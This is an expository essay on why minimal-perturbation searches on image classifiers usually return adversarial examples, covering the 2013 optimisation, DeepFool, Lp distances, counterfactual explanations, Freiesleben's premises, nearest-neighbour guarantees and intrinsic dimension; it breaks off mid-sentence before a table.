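# Why the smallest change that flips an image classifier usually produces an error

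## What does a minimal-perturbation search do, and what does it return?

An image classifier is a program that gives a digital image one label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. Most are neural networks, which compute the label through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numerical weights in that arithmetic until the outputs match the labels of a large set of example images. A well-trained network also labels most new images of the same kind correctly. But *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported that such a network could mislabel an image it had labelled correctly after a change so slight that a person would hardly see it. The paper called these altered images adversarial examples.

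They found these images with a minimal-perturbation search, an optimisation that looks for the closest input to a given one that the classifier labels differently. With an ordinarily trained deep network, the classifier is nearly always wrong about the image the search returns. For example, if the search starts from a picture of a 3, the closest image labelled "7" is nearly always still a 3, with faint speckle on it. The definition of the search also allows for a correct label, because the closest image could have been a 3 redrawn far enough to be a real 7. To explain why the result is usually an error, we need to specify what the search minimises and the space it moves through.

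### Images as points

A greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, as in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016). Listing these values in a fixed order makes the image a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel. The handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test collection, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a point in a space of 784 dimensions. A colour image needs three values per pixel, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. The input space is the set of all possible pixel arrays of a given size. A point picked at random from this space looks like television static.

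A typical network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It labels every possible input, even random static, because the list of labels usually has no entry for "none of these". The classifier therefore divides the input space into regions, one for each label, though a region may consist of many separate pieces. The decision boundary is the set of points where the output changes from one label to another and the two highest scores tie.

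A classifier's decision boundary is easy to draw when its inputs have only two coordinates. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) imagines a bank whose loan classifier uses only an applicant's salary and number of pets. The boundary is a line across the chart, with approvals above and rejections below. An applicant just under the line, with one pet and a salary of €28,000, can cross it by earning €1,000 more or by buying two more pets. For MNIST digits, the boundary is a 783-dimensional surface that nobody can picture, but crossing it still changes the classification.

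### The search as an optimisation problem

Write x for the original image, r for the change added to it, f for the classifier and l for the label wanted. For images with m pixel values, Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as follows:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

Here ‖r‖₂ is the straight-line length of r. The first condition is that the classifier gives x + r the target label, and the second is that every pixel stays between black and white. If several images are equally close, the search may return any of them. In a variant with no target label, the only condition on the label is f(x + r) ≠ f(x). This is equivalent to running the search once for each label other than f(x) and keeping the closest result.

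A label jumps from one value to the next without any slope to follow, so an optimiser can do little with the condition f(x + r) = l. Szegedy and colleagues replaced it with a loss, a continuous quantity that is large when the network gives l a low probability and falls as that probability rises. This gives the penalty form:

minimise c‖r‖ + loss_f(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]^m

They solved it with L-BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope of a function and estimates its curvature from recent steps. The constant c sets the price of distance. If c is large, the cheapest solution stays near x and the label does not change. If c is tiny, the loss dominates and the solution travels well past the boundary. So one solves the problem repeatedly for different values of c, and the closest image with label l comes from the largest c that still produces it. (The 2013 text asks for the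 minimum c, which looks like a slip, since c multiplies the distance. Carlini and Wagner restate the step as a search for whichever c gives the closest result.)

Szegedy and colleagues point out that this procedure would find the true minimum if the loss were convex, with a single valley. But a deep network's loss has many valleys as a function of the pixels, and the optimiser stops in whichever one it reaches. The distance to the image it returns is therefore only an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, and a closer image that flips the classifier may exist.

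Later searches found closer images. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) compared its algorithm with the 2013 method on four networks trained on MNIST or on the small colour images of CIFAR-10. The 2013 method's changes were larger in every case, by roughly 4 to 30 per cent. DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change either. For small networks, verification software can prove that no closer image with a different label exists. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used such software to check Carlini and Wagner's search, which often came within 6.6 to 13 per cent of the true minimum. Exact methods could not then handle large networks, so for those "minimal" has to mean the smallest change anyone found.

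The gap probably matters little for explaining why the result is an error. If the image the search returns is still plainly a 3, an image slightly closer to the original is very likely a 3 as well. The gap matters more for measuring defences, because a weak search overestimates robust accuracy, the share of test images classified correctly for every perturbation up to a stated size. The verification study avoided that problem when it tested adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained on perturbed images that a search finds during training, each with its original label. On the study's small MNIST networks, adversarial training increased the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 423 per cent on average.

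### The linear case

For one kind of classifier the answer needs no search at all. Suppose there are two labels and the score is a weighted sum of the pixels, f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. A positive score gives one label and a negative score the other. The boundary f(x) = 0 is then flat, and, leaving the pixel range aside, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give the smallest change from a starting image x₀ to the boundary in closed form:

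r = −(f(x₀) / ‖w‖²) w, with length |w·x₀ + b| / ‖w‖

Any change r that moves x₀ onto the boundary must satisfy w·r = −f(x₀). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·r| is at most ‖w‖‖r‖, so r must be at least |f(x₀)| / ‖w‖ long. Only a change parallel to w can be that short.

With w = (3, 4) and b = −2, the two-pixel image x₀ = (0.6, 0.8) has a score of 1.8 + 3.2 − 2 = 3. Since ‖w‖ = 5, the boundary is 3/5 = 0.6 away. The smallest change that reaches it is −(3/25)(3, 4) = (−0.36, −0.48), which gives the image (0.24, 0.32) and a score of exactly zero. Darkening only the second pixel would also reach the boundary, but it takes a step of 0.75. A score of zero is a tie, so in practice the search goes slightly further; Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen the final step by 2 per cent.

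When a linear classifier has several labels, each rival label k has its own flat boundary with the current label j, at distance |f_k(x₀) − f_j(x₀)| / ‖w_k − w_j‖ from the image x₀. The smallest change that flips the label crosses the nearest of these boundaries. DeepFool extends this search to deep networks by treating the network as linear around the current image and using the slopes of its scores in place of w. It moves the image to the nearest boundary of that approximation, recomputes the slopes there, and repeats until the label changes.

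In the linear formula, the direction of the step depends only on w, so the images of the other class affect it only through any influence they had on w during training.

### How large is a change?

"Closest" depends on how one measures distance. The usual choices belong to the family of Lp distances, which compare two images pixel by pixel. If v is the list of differences between them, the distance is ‖v‖_p = (Σ|v_i|^p)^(1/p). L1 adds up the sizes of the changes, L2 is straight-line distance, and L-infinity, the limit for very large p, is the largest single change. L0 simply counts the pixels that differ. Here are three ways of altering a four-pixel image:

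| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two pixels, by 0.3 and 0.4 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels by 0.25 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

All three changes are the same size under L2, but the single large change is the smallest under L1 and the evenly spread one is the smallest under L-infinity. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit by about 0.018, which is less than five steps on the usual scale of 256 grey levels, gives an L2 distance of 0.5.

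For the same classifier and starting image, the choice of distance changes which image the search returns. In the two-pixel example, the smallest L2 change darkens the pixels by 0.36 and 0.48. The smallest L1 change leaves the first pixel alone and darkens the second by 0.75, because the second has the larger weight. The smallest L-infinity change darkens both by about 0.43. Carlini and Wagner, who built searches for L0, L2 and L-infinity, concede that no such distance perfectly matches human judgements of similarity.

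### The same objective as a way of explaining decisions

A few years later the same optimisation turned up in a legal debate. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted to give people an account of automated decisions that does not require them to understand the algorithm. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the bank would have granted the loan at £45,000. To find such statements they look for an input x′ that minimises

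λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the person wants, f(x′) is now a numerical score, d is a distance and λ is a weight, which they raise until the output comes close enough to y′. Ordinary training holds the data fixed and adjusts the weights of the model; here the model stays fixed and the input moves. The structure is that of the 2013 penalty form, a distance term plus a label term. The only difference in the weighting is that λ multiplies the label term where c multiplied the distance, so raising λ does the same work as lowering c.

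Wachter and colleagues called DeepFool's minimal perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues later argued in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (2021) that Wachter's counterfactual search, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's search can return the same point if the model is roughly linear around the input and the methods' settings are matched.

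Wachter and colleagues did change the distance. They recommend L1, which tends to alter few features, and divide the change in each feature by that feature's typical spread in the data, so that features that vary widely can change more. One of their experiments shows why they thought the choice of distance needed care. A small network predicted first-year law school grades from earlier grades, an entrance exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. Using plain squared distance, they searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average, and got race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, which are impossible under that coding. Neither term of the objective excludes impossible inputs, so the researchers had to force the variable to 0 or 1 themselves.

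### Counterfactual, misclassified, adversarial

If one objective produces both helpful explanations and embarrassing errors, the objective cannot be what separates them. Freiesleben proposes definitions that locate the difference elsewhere. For a classifier f, an original input x and a distance d:

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative closer to x than some tolerance ε, which the user picks.
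- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An input is misclassified if f gives it a label other than its true label, the one that competent human judges would give.
- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that is misclassified.

The search returns a counterfactual, or an approximation to one. The definition of a counterfactual needs only f and d. Calling an image an adversarial example also requires knowing its true label, which does not appear in the 2013 problem, its penalty form, the linear formula or the objective of Wachter and colleagues. Somebody therefore has to look at the returned image to establish whether it is also an error.

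Freiesleben illustrates the difference between counterfactuals and adversarials with an imaginary classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. Given a 3, the search might still return a 9 that resembles it. That 9 would be a valid counterfactual, but there would be no adversarials to find. If a classifier has already mislabelled x, the search may return an image that it labels correctly. Some inputs, such as static or a scrawl halfway between a 3 and an 8, have no true label. By these definitions, they cannot be misclassified and so cannot be adversarials, whatever label the classifier gives them.

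Researchers rarely ask people to label each result. They assume that a very small change leaves the true label unchanged. Szegedy and colleagues reasoned that imperceptible changes do not normally turn one kind of object into another. This assumption is safe for noise nobody can see, but becomes less safe as the changes grow. Freiesleben considers it a weakness of the field that its methods reach misclassification in images "more or less by accident".

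### Where the images lie

An accident that happens almost every time should have a reason, and his explanation depends on where real images sit in the input space. Theorists treat the training images as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution, which makes some pixel arrays likely and most of them practically impossible. A handwritten 3 can vary in slant, thickness, size and the curl of its strokes, but the number of such variations is small compared with 784 independent pixels. Natural images therefore lie on or near a thin, lower-dimensional part of the space, called the data manifold, much as a crumpled sheet of paper takes up little of a room. An image on the manifold is on-manifold. It becomes off-manifold if it is pushed away in a low-variance direction, one along which the training images differ very little. For example, the corners of MNIST digits are almost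 always black, so brightening a corner pixel moves a digit in a low-variance direction.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, describe a class boundary that separates two classes on the manifold and extends into the surrounding space. The classifier assigns a label to every point in that space too, even though there are no training images there to check those labels against.

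An unseen region is any part of the input space with few or no training images, and it need not be off the manifold. In Freiesleben's loan example, an applicant with a negative number of pets is meaningless and one with five million pets is unrealistic, but an applicant with four pets and a salary of €29,000 is ordinary and just missing from the data. Similarly, a digit in slightly unusual handwriting may fall into a gap between the training examples and still have an obvious true label. Researchers disagree about which kind of unseen input the search usually finds. Wachter and colleagues suggest, informally, that perturbed images lie just outside the space of real images, whereas Freiesleben thinks that many of them are realistic images the classifier never saw.

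## Why would the nearest input with a different label be unseen and misclassified?

People who run the search on a loan classifier usually get usable advice for rejected applicants, while people who run it on an image classifier usually get errors. Freiesleben calls this contrast "the crucial question", because the optimisation problem is the same in both cases. His answer for images develops ideas from Szegedy and colleagues and from Tanay and Griffin. It has five premises:

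1. Image classifiers do reasonably well on their training images and on inputs highly similar to them.
2. In unseen regions they have to extrapolate, and they do worse. The label they give an input there is not trustworthy and need not match the labels they give to its neighbours.
3. The input space has so many dimensions that the training images and the data manifold take up only a tiny part of it. Meaningless, unrealistic and unseen inputs far outnumber the training images.
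4. The classifier still assigns every input to one of a small number of classes.
5. Training images of different classes lie far apart.

He concludes that an input close to a given image but classified differently is probably unseen, unrealistic or meaningless, so the classifier is unreliable there and has probably mislabelled it.

The claim that the input is unseen depends mostly on the distance between classes. Suppose a search starts from a training image of a 3, and the nearest training image with any other label is 10 units away. The search finds an image 1 unit away that the classifier labels 7. By the triangle inequality, that image is at least 9 units from every 7 in the training set.

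It is less clear how the small number of classes contributes. The classifier must label every input, so an unfamiliar input may get a different label from its neighbour, but having fewer classes does not make this more likely. If labels in unseen regions were effectively random, a classifier with two classes would assign the original label half the time, and one with a thousand classes would almost never assign it.

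The step from "unseen" to "misclassified" is weaker, because test images are unseen too and a well-trained network labels most of them correctly. The argument therefore needs the input to lie in a region where test images are also rare. Szegedy and colleagues proposed something similar. According to Freiesleben's summary, they suggested that adversarial examples occupy low-probability parts of the data manifold, so they appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and a network can score well on both despite them.

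There is also a tension with the first premise, because an image 1 unit away from a training 3 is highly similar to it in pixel terms, so the classifier should do well on it. The premises are consistent only if "highly similar" means differing only in ways that real images vary, such as having a little more slant, and not just being a small pixel distance apart.

### Distances that ignore how variables go together

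Freiesleben also thinks the effect is stronger when the distance is conceptually unjustified, meaning that it places inputs close together that are not similar "from a conceptual standpoint". In his loan example, such a distance might put an applicant with no pets and an income of €10,000 close to one with 22 pets and the same income. The imaginary classifier approves the second applicant, who would then be a candidate counterfactual for the first. But hardly anyone on that income could afford 22 pets, so the change breaks a real-life dependence between income and number of pets.

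Neighbouring pixels depend on each other much more strongly than pets and income do. A distance that treats every pixel separately doesn't account for those dependencies, so the search can end up in regions that the training images cover less well. He considers it an open empirical question whether a better distance would return fewer errors.

He explains the better results on loan tables in similar terms. The variables in these tables depend on each other in simpler ways, and people looking for counterfactuals tend to choose distance measures that favor changing only a few variables, which often leaves the dependencies intact. They also often add constraints that keep the result near real data. He thinks classifiers for such tables extrapolate better too, partly because it is easier to build background knowledge into them, though he cites no measurements for this.

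### Impossible images, or only unseen ones?

Wachter and colleagues offered a different explanation, suggesting informally that perturbed images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They borrowed the idea of a "closest possible world" from the philosophy of counterfactuals. On David Lewis's account, "if S had happened, Q would have happened" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world where S happens. A good counterfactual therefore has to describe a possible world, and Wachter and colleagues warned that this matters at least as much as finding a close one. Freiesleben reports their view as being that adversarial examples often come from "impossible worlds", which is stronger than their own wording about perturbed images.

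He disagrees, arguing that completely unrealistic or meaningless inputs lie further from the original. He thinks the dangerous inputs are the realistic ones missing from the classifier's training data.

Part of this dispute is about the word "realistic". A 3 with faint speckle is realistic in that anybody would read it as a 3, but it may be unrealistic in that no pen and scanner would ever produce that speckle. A small distance from a real image is evidence of the first kind of realism but not the second. For example, brightening one corner pixel of a digit by 1 per cent moves the image off the data manifold, though nobody would see the difference. An image can therefore be "slightly outside" the space of real images and still be very close to one.

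Freiesleben is not entirely consistent on this point either. Later in the paper he writes that misclassified inputs are often easier to reach at the edges of the data manifold or slightly outside it. His premise about distance also implies that the search breaks regularities found in real images.

His definitions give him a reason to want realistic inputs. Meaningless inputs have no true label, so a flip on one isn't an error. If the search mostly returned such inputs, his conclusion would fail under his own definitions. Typical adversarial images avoid this problem because people still agree on what they show.

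### Does the difference lie in what the variables mean?

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject the appeal to possible worlds, though they grant that noise with such specific properties seems unlikely to occur by chance. People live among manipulated images, and adversarial images have fooled classifiers even after researchers printed them and photographed them with low-quality cameras.

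Browne and Swift are also unpersuaded that the trouble comes from distances that spread tiny changes over many pixels, the other difference Wachter and colleagues had pointed to. Su and colleagues had built an attack that alters a single pixel, and Browne and Swift report that in most cases this was enough to move an image to at least one wrong label. The change is sparse and visible, but it still doesn't usefully explain the decision.

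Their own answer is semantics, the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Income and exam grades stand for things people can reason about, so a change in them can serve as a reason. The redness of one pixel doesn't help anyone understand why a network labelled a picture "building". In their view, the two searches are formally equivalent and differ only in what the coordinates mean to the person who receives the explanation. They imagine a network with an internal unit that responds to hubcaps. They say it would be an explanation to tell someone that the network would have called the picture a car if that unit's activation had been 0.87 instead of 0.32.

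Freiesleben agrees that the difference between counterfactuals and adversarial examples is semantic, but denies that the meaning of the inputs can define it. Researchers have produced adversarial examples for tabular data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant to the decision, and others have produced meaningful counterfactuals for images. In Freiesleben's loan example, every variable on the form has a plain meaning, yet the classifier wrongly approves an applicant who declares two more pets than she has.

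That example also shows a limit to how far semantics can explain the errors. Browne and Swift give a plausible account of what makes a change intelligible to a person, but intelligibility doesn't determine whether the new label is correct. So their account, even if right, doesn't explain why the search nearly always finds an image that the classifier gets wrong.

### A classifier with no errors to find

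Freiesleben separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples by imagining a perfect classifier that is always right. Searching for the smallest change that flips its label from "3" to "9" can return a genuine 9 but never an error. Some scrawls between the clear 3s and the clear 9s have no true label, and the perfect classifier has to label those as well. It may switch from "3" to "9" anywhere among them, so the nearest input it labels "9" could be an ambiguous scrawl instead of a clear 9. Freiesleben's distinction still holds, because labeling a scrawl that has no true label is not an error.

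The perfect classifier also helps to test his explanation of the errors. It could share a real network's input space, few training images, large distances between classes and short list of labels. It violates only the premise that extrapolation is unreliable. Sparse data in a huge space therefore cannot produce the errors alone. They depend on how the classifier extrapolates and how close to the training images its mistakes begin.

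### When every flip is an error

Take an image x that the classifier labels correctly. Let t be the distance from x to the nearest image that competent judges would no longer give the same label, and let b be the distance to the nearest image that the classifier labels differently. If b is smaller than t, the image that an exact search finds at distance b still has the true label of x, so the classifier's different label is an error. This step does not depend on the training data or the number of dimensions.

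Conversely, the search can return a correctly labelled image of another class only if b is at least t, which means that the classifier makes no mistake on any image closer to x than t. One mistake within that distance is enough to prevent this, because the search will return that mistake or a nearer one. A classifier could therefore be right about almost every image near x and still fail, which makes the frequency of errors less surprising than it first appears.

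We still need to explain why b is smaller than t for nearly every starting image. Freiesleben writes that "the probability is high" that a close input with another label comes from a region where the classifier is unreliable, but he doesn't specify a probability distribution. His comparison between the number of unseen inputs and the number of training images suggests drawing points at random from the input space. Most of that space looks like static, but the search finds the closest flip, which is nearly a copy of the starting image. If a classifier were wrong about one in a billion images within some distance of a 3, a random draw from those images would almost never hit an error, but an exact search would always return one.

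A better-defined probability is how often the search ends in an error when we draw the starting image from the training distribution. Experimenters can estimate this, but they can't calculate it from the five premises, because the premises don't specify how far b is from t for a typical image.

### The nearest-neighbour comparison

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which is much simpler than a network, shows what the premises leave out. In its simplest form, it stores its training images and gives each input the label of the closest one. It has as many unseen regions as a network trained on the same images. It also labels every input, including static, however far away the closest training image is.

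Yet it cannot flip near a training image. Suppose again that x is a training 3 and that the nearest training image of any other class is 10 units away. Move 4 units from x in any direction. The new image is 4 units from x and at least 6 from every training image of another class, so the closest training image must be x itself or another 3, and the label stays "3". In general, let D be the distance from x to the nearest training image z of another class. For any image x′ closer to x than D/2,

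d(x′, z) ≥ D − d(x, x′) > D/2 > d(x, x′)

and the same holds for all the other training images outside the class of x, since they are at least as far from x as z is. The label cannot change before half the distance to the nearest image of another class. The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it covers all the distances in the table of four-pixel changes above.

For MNIST, this guarantee covers changes much larger than typical adversarial ones. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.737 as the smallest L-infinity distance between training digits of different classes, so at least one pixel must change by about 0.37 to flip a nearest-neighbour classifier's label for a training digit. The paper lists 0.1 as a typical size for adversarial changes on MNIST.

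The image at the flip also differs from what searches on ordinary networks return, which is a plain 3 with the wrong label. Under L2, if no other training 3 is in the way, the closest flip lies just past the midpoint between x and z. If z is an 8, that image is an even blend of the two digits, like a double exposure, and people might well disagree about its label. It is certainly unseen and probably unrealistic, as Freiesleben predicts for a close input with another label.

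The comparison has limits. A nearest-neighbour classifier can be poor at recognising photographs, because the closest photograph in pixel terms may show something else. The guarantee of D/2 also holds only for training images. If a new 3 is 6 units from the nearest training 3 and 10 units from the nearest training image of another class, a change of just over 2 units could flip it, since each unit of movement can add one to the first distance and subtract one from the second. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) states that robustness requires oppositely labelled points to be far apart and test points to be close to training data. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes a similar point about an image that is far from other classes but also quite far from its own, and adds a requirement that each class be clustered.

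Yang and colleagues remove the restriction to training images by considering an idealised classifier. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest possible image of each class, including images nobody has collected, and picks the closest class. Suppose all classes are at least 2r apart. A genuine 3 is then at distance 0 from the 3s and at least 2r from every other class. A change shorter than r leaves it less than r from the 3s and more than r from every other class, so the label can't flip. They point out that this classifier differs from a nearest-neighbour one on any finite sample. Nobody has the complete set of possible 3s, so the result proves only that such a classifier exists. But they also constructed proof-of-concept neural networks that were accurate and robust on some image datasets.

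Because the classes are far apart, a small change that flips the label is unlikely to produce an image that actually belongs to another class, as Freiesleben says. The same distances would also allow a classifier to keep its label for a long way around every image, so they cannot explain why such small changes flip networks.

The proof by Yang and colleagues gives a minimum distance at which the label can change. Suppose the score for the correct label leads the runner-up by M, and no score changes by more than L per unit of distance. Each unit of movement can shrink the lead by at most 2L, so the label cannot change before a distance of M/(2L). With a lead of 2, a flip takes at least 1 unit if L is 1, but could happen after 0.1 if L is 10. A network that flips very close to a training image must therefore have a small lead there or scores that change steeply in some direction, and none of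 the five premises explains why training would produce either. Tanay and Griffin try to explain this by proposing that the boundary tilts towards the data in low-variance directions. Freiesleben suspects that something beyond distance is involved. He writes that the networks have not really learned the robust concepts that people use to distinguish objects.

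## How much of image space do the training images cover?

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible levels for each pixel, can take 256^784 different forms, or about 10^1888. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so Freiesleben is right that they take up only a tiny part of the input space. But this count gives little support to his conclusion, because nearly all of the possible images look like random noise and are far from any image the search returns. The count also depends on the file format. Using only black and white would reduce it to about 10^236, and copying each pixel into a block of four would raise it to about 10^7552, though people would find the digits about as easy to read in all three formats.

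### Variables instead of pixels

A more useful number is the intrinsic dimension of a set of images, which is how many variables it takes to describe them. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. On a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours within reach. On a sheet it quadruples the number, and in d dimensions it multiplies it by 2^d. When d is large, an image's second-nearest neighbour is therefore only slightly further away than its nearest. If T_j(x) is the distance from image x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the estimate at x from k neighbours is

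m_k(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ_{j<k} log(T_k(x)/T_j(x)) ]^(−1)

With two neighbours, the estimate is 1/log(T₂/T₁), so a second neighbour 5 per cent further away than the first suggests about 20 dimensions. Pope and colleagues used between 3 and 20 neighbours and combined the estimates across images. They got 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 values per image. The method assumes that images are evenly spread within small neighbourhoods, which may not hold for photographs. To check the method, they applied it to artificial images from a generator with ten free inputs, and the estimates were near ten.

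They also tested whether learning depends on the number of intrinsic dimensions or the number of pixels. Networks trained to tell artificial pictures of two dog breeds apart needed more training images when the pictures had more intrinsic dimensions. Resizing the pictures from 16 pixels a side up to 256 had little or no effect on how many training images the networks needed.

Pixel count seems to affect how small a perturbation can cause an error. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compared datasets with the same content at different resolutions. The smallest change that reached a given attack success rate shrank steadily as resolution rose. So extra pixels may bring errors closer to each image even if they barely affect ordinary accuracy.

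Suppose that 20 variables describe the images in CIFAR-10 and that each variable has ten distinguishable settings, which gives 10^20 combinations, or cells. Even if each of the 50,000 training images fell in a different cell, they would fill only one cell in 2 × 10^15. This estimate is crude, because some combinations may be impossible and real images probably crowd into some cells more than others. It also depends heavily on the number of settings. With only two per variable, there are about a million cells, and the training images could fill up to 5 per cent of them. Most realistic images are unseen in either case, which supports Freiesleben's view that an input can be realistic and missing from the training data. But the estimate doesn't show that the search for the smallest change finds such inputs rather than inputs just off the data manifold.

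### How far apart are the classes?

Freiesleben's premise that training images of different classes lie far apart is easier to check. Yang and colleagues found, for each training image, the closest training image with a different label, and did the same for each test image. This table gives the smallest L-infinity distances they found, beside the perturbation sizes that researchers usually allow:

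| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Usual perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some ImageNet classes) | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The smallest distance between training images of different classes is 3 times the usual perturbation for SVHN, about 7 times for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 36 times for Restricted ImageNet. A boundary halfway between the closest pair in CIFAR-10 would leave room for a change of 0.106, more than three times the usual 0.031. The SVHN distance, 0.094, holds only after removing three of the 73,257 training examples, because one image appears twice with different labels and another is very noisy. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet are three pairs of duplicates and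 two other noisy images.

These distances show that the labels don't conflict at the scale of the usual perturbations, but they don't show that each class forms a tight cluster. Two images are at least 0.212 apart under L-infinity if any one of their 3,072 values differs by that much, and two different photographs of cats could easily differ by more. The distances also come from a sample, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the full classes may come closer together in images too rare to appear in the test sets. *OCCAM* (2024) found that classes were also typically separated in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, under L1, L2 and L-infinity, though it measured distances between features that networks had computed from the images.

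### Test images are outside the training data too

Whether the premise about extrapolation holds depends on how extrapolation is defined. Under a common definition, a model interpolates on a new image inside the convex hull of the training images and extrapolates on one outside it. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training images, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. Each average is a blend of images, like a multiple exposure on film. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and argue that in more than about 100 dimensions, a new image is almost never inside the hull.

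One theorem concerns points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the convex hull of the sample if the sample has fewer than 2^(d/2)/d points, and almost surely inside if it has more. The theorem applies in the limit of large d, but as a rough guide, the threshold at d = 100 is about 10^13 points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape is near its surface, so new points fall outside the hull even when they come from the same distribution as the old ones.

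A low intrinsic dimension doesn't make new points more likely to fall inside the hull of the training data. One variable is enough to describe a position on a circle, but no point on a circle is a weighted average of other points on it. Balestriero and colleagues simulated data on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The sample size needed to keep new points inside the hull grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the curve.

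They found the same pattern in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet. When they cut patches from the images or shrank them, the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially with the number of values per image, and was negligible well before the images reached full size. They also tested the 512 features that a network trained on ImageNet computes from each image. With 10 randomly chosen features, at least 90 per cent of test images were inside the hull for each dataset. With 30, the share was 14 per cent for MNIST, 1 per cent for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that all test images fall outside the hull, although it describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited".

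Networks nevertheless label most test images correctly. In 2021, Pope and colleagues listed the best published test accuracies as 99.84 per cent for MNIST, 99.37 for CIFAR-10 and 88.55 for ImageNet. So a classifier doesn't mislabel an image merely because it is unseen or outside the hull.

Pixel distance from the training data doesn't distinguish the errors from the correct labels either. Suppose the network correctly labels a test image that is 5 units from its nearest training image, and a change of 0.5 units flips the label. By the triangle inequality, the changed image is between 4.5 and 5.5 units from its nearest training image, so it is about as far from the training data as the original and may even be closer.

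Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objects that interpolation should be measured in neither pixel space nor the space of raw features. He trained small networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 activations in the last layer before the output. He compressed these with an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input after passing it through a narrow layer. Four to eight numbers per image were enough to preserve the original network's accuracy, and in a space with so few dimensions nearly all test images were inside the hull.

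With 16 numbers, only about half the test images were inside the hull, so he could compare them with the images outside. Being inside did not reliably predict a correct label. The distance to the nearest training image predicted this better, and test images close to a training image were usually labelled correctly even outside the hull. The main exception, for some of the distances he tried, was a group of networks that performed poorly on CIFAR-10.

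This supports a weaker version of Freiesleben's premise, in which errors become more common as images get further from the training data in the network's representation. A tiny change in pixels could then cause an error by moving the image a long way in that representation, but whether it moves the image that far depends on the network.

### The images a network is confident about

Another way to study coverage is to ask how much of the input space a network confidently assigns to each class. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue that the answer explains adversarial examples. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class c as

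{x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where D is the number of values in an image and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to c. Despite the name, this set has no direct connection to the data manifold, so "confident region" is a clearer term for it.

The procedure for sampling the confident region for "cat" starts with random noise, each value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat", clips any value that leaves the allowed range, and stops when the probability passes 0.9. Repeating this produced up to a million images per class for the CIFAR-10 networks.

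The dimension estimates describe how the sampled images spread out. In the strict mathematical sense, every confident region that contains an image has the full D dimensions, because a network's probabilities vary continuously with its input. An image with a probability above 0.9 can therefore move slightly in any direction and stay above 0.9.

One of them is the participation ratio. If λ₁, …, λ_D are the variances of the sample along its principal directions, it is

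d_PR = (Σλ_j)² / Σλ_j²

Ten equal variances, with zeros elsewhere, give exactly 10. Variances of 9 and 1 give 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the spread is in one direction. The other estimate uses nearest neighbours and is based on the same ratio T₂/T₁ as the two-neighbour example above. It is too low unless the sample size grows exponentially with the dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their high values as lower bounds.

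They applied both estimates to a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on ordinary test images and a robust accuracy of zero. They also examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and a standard ImageNet network called ResNet-50:

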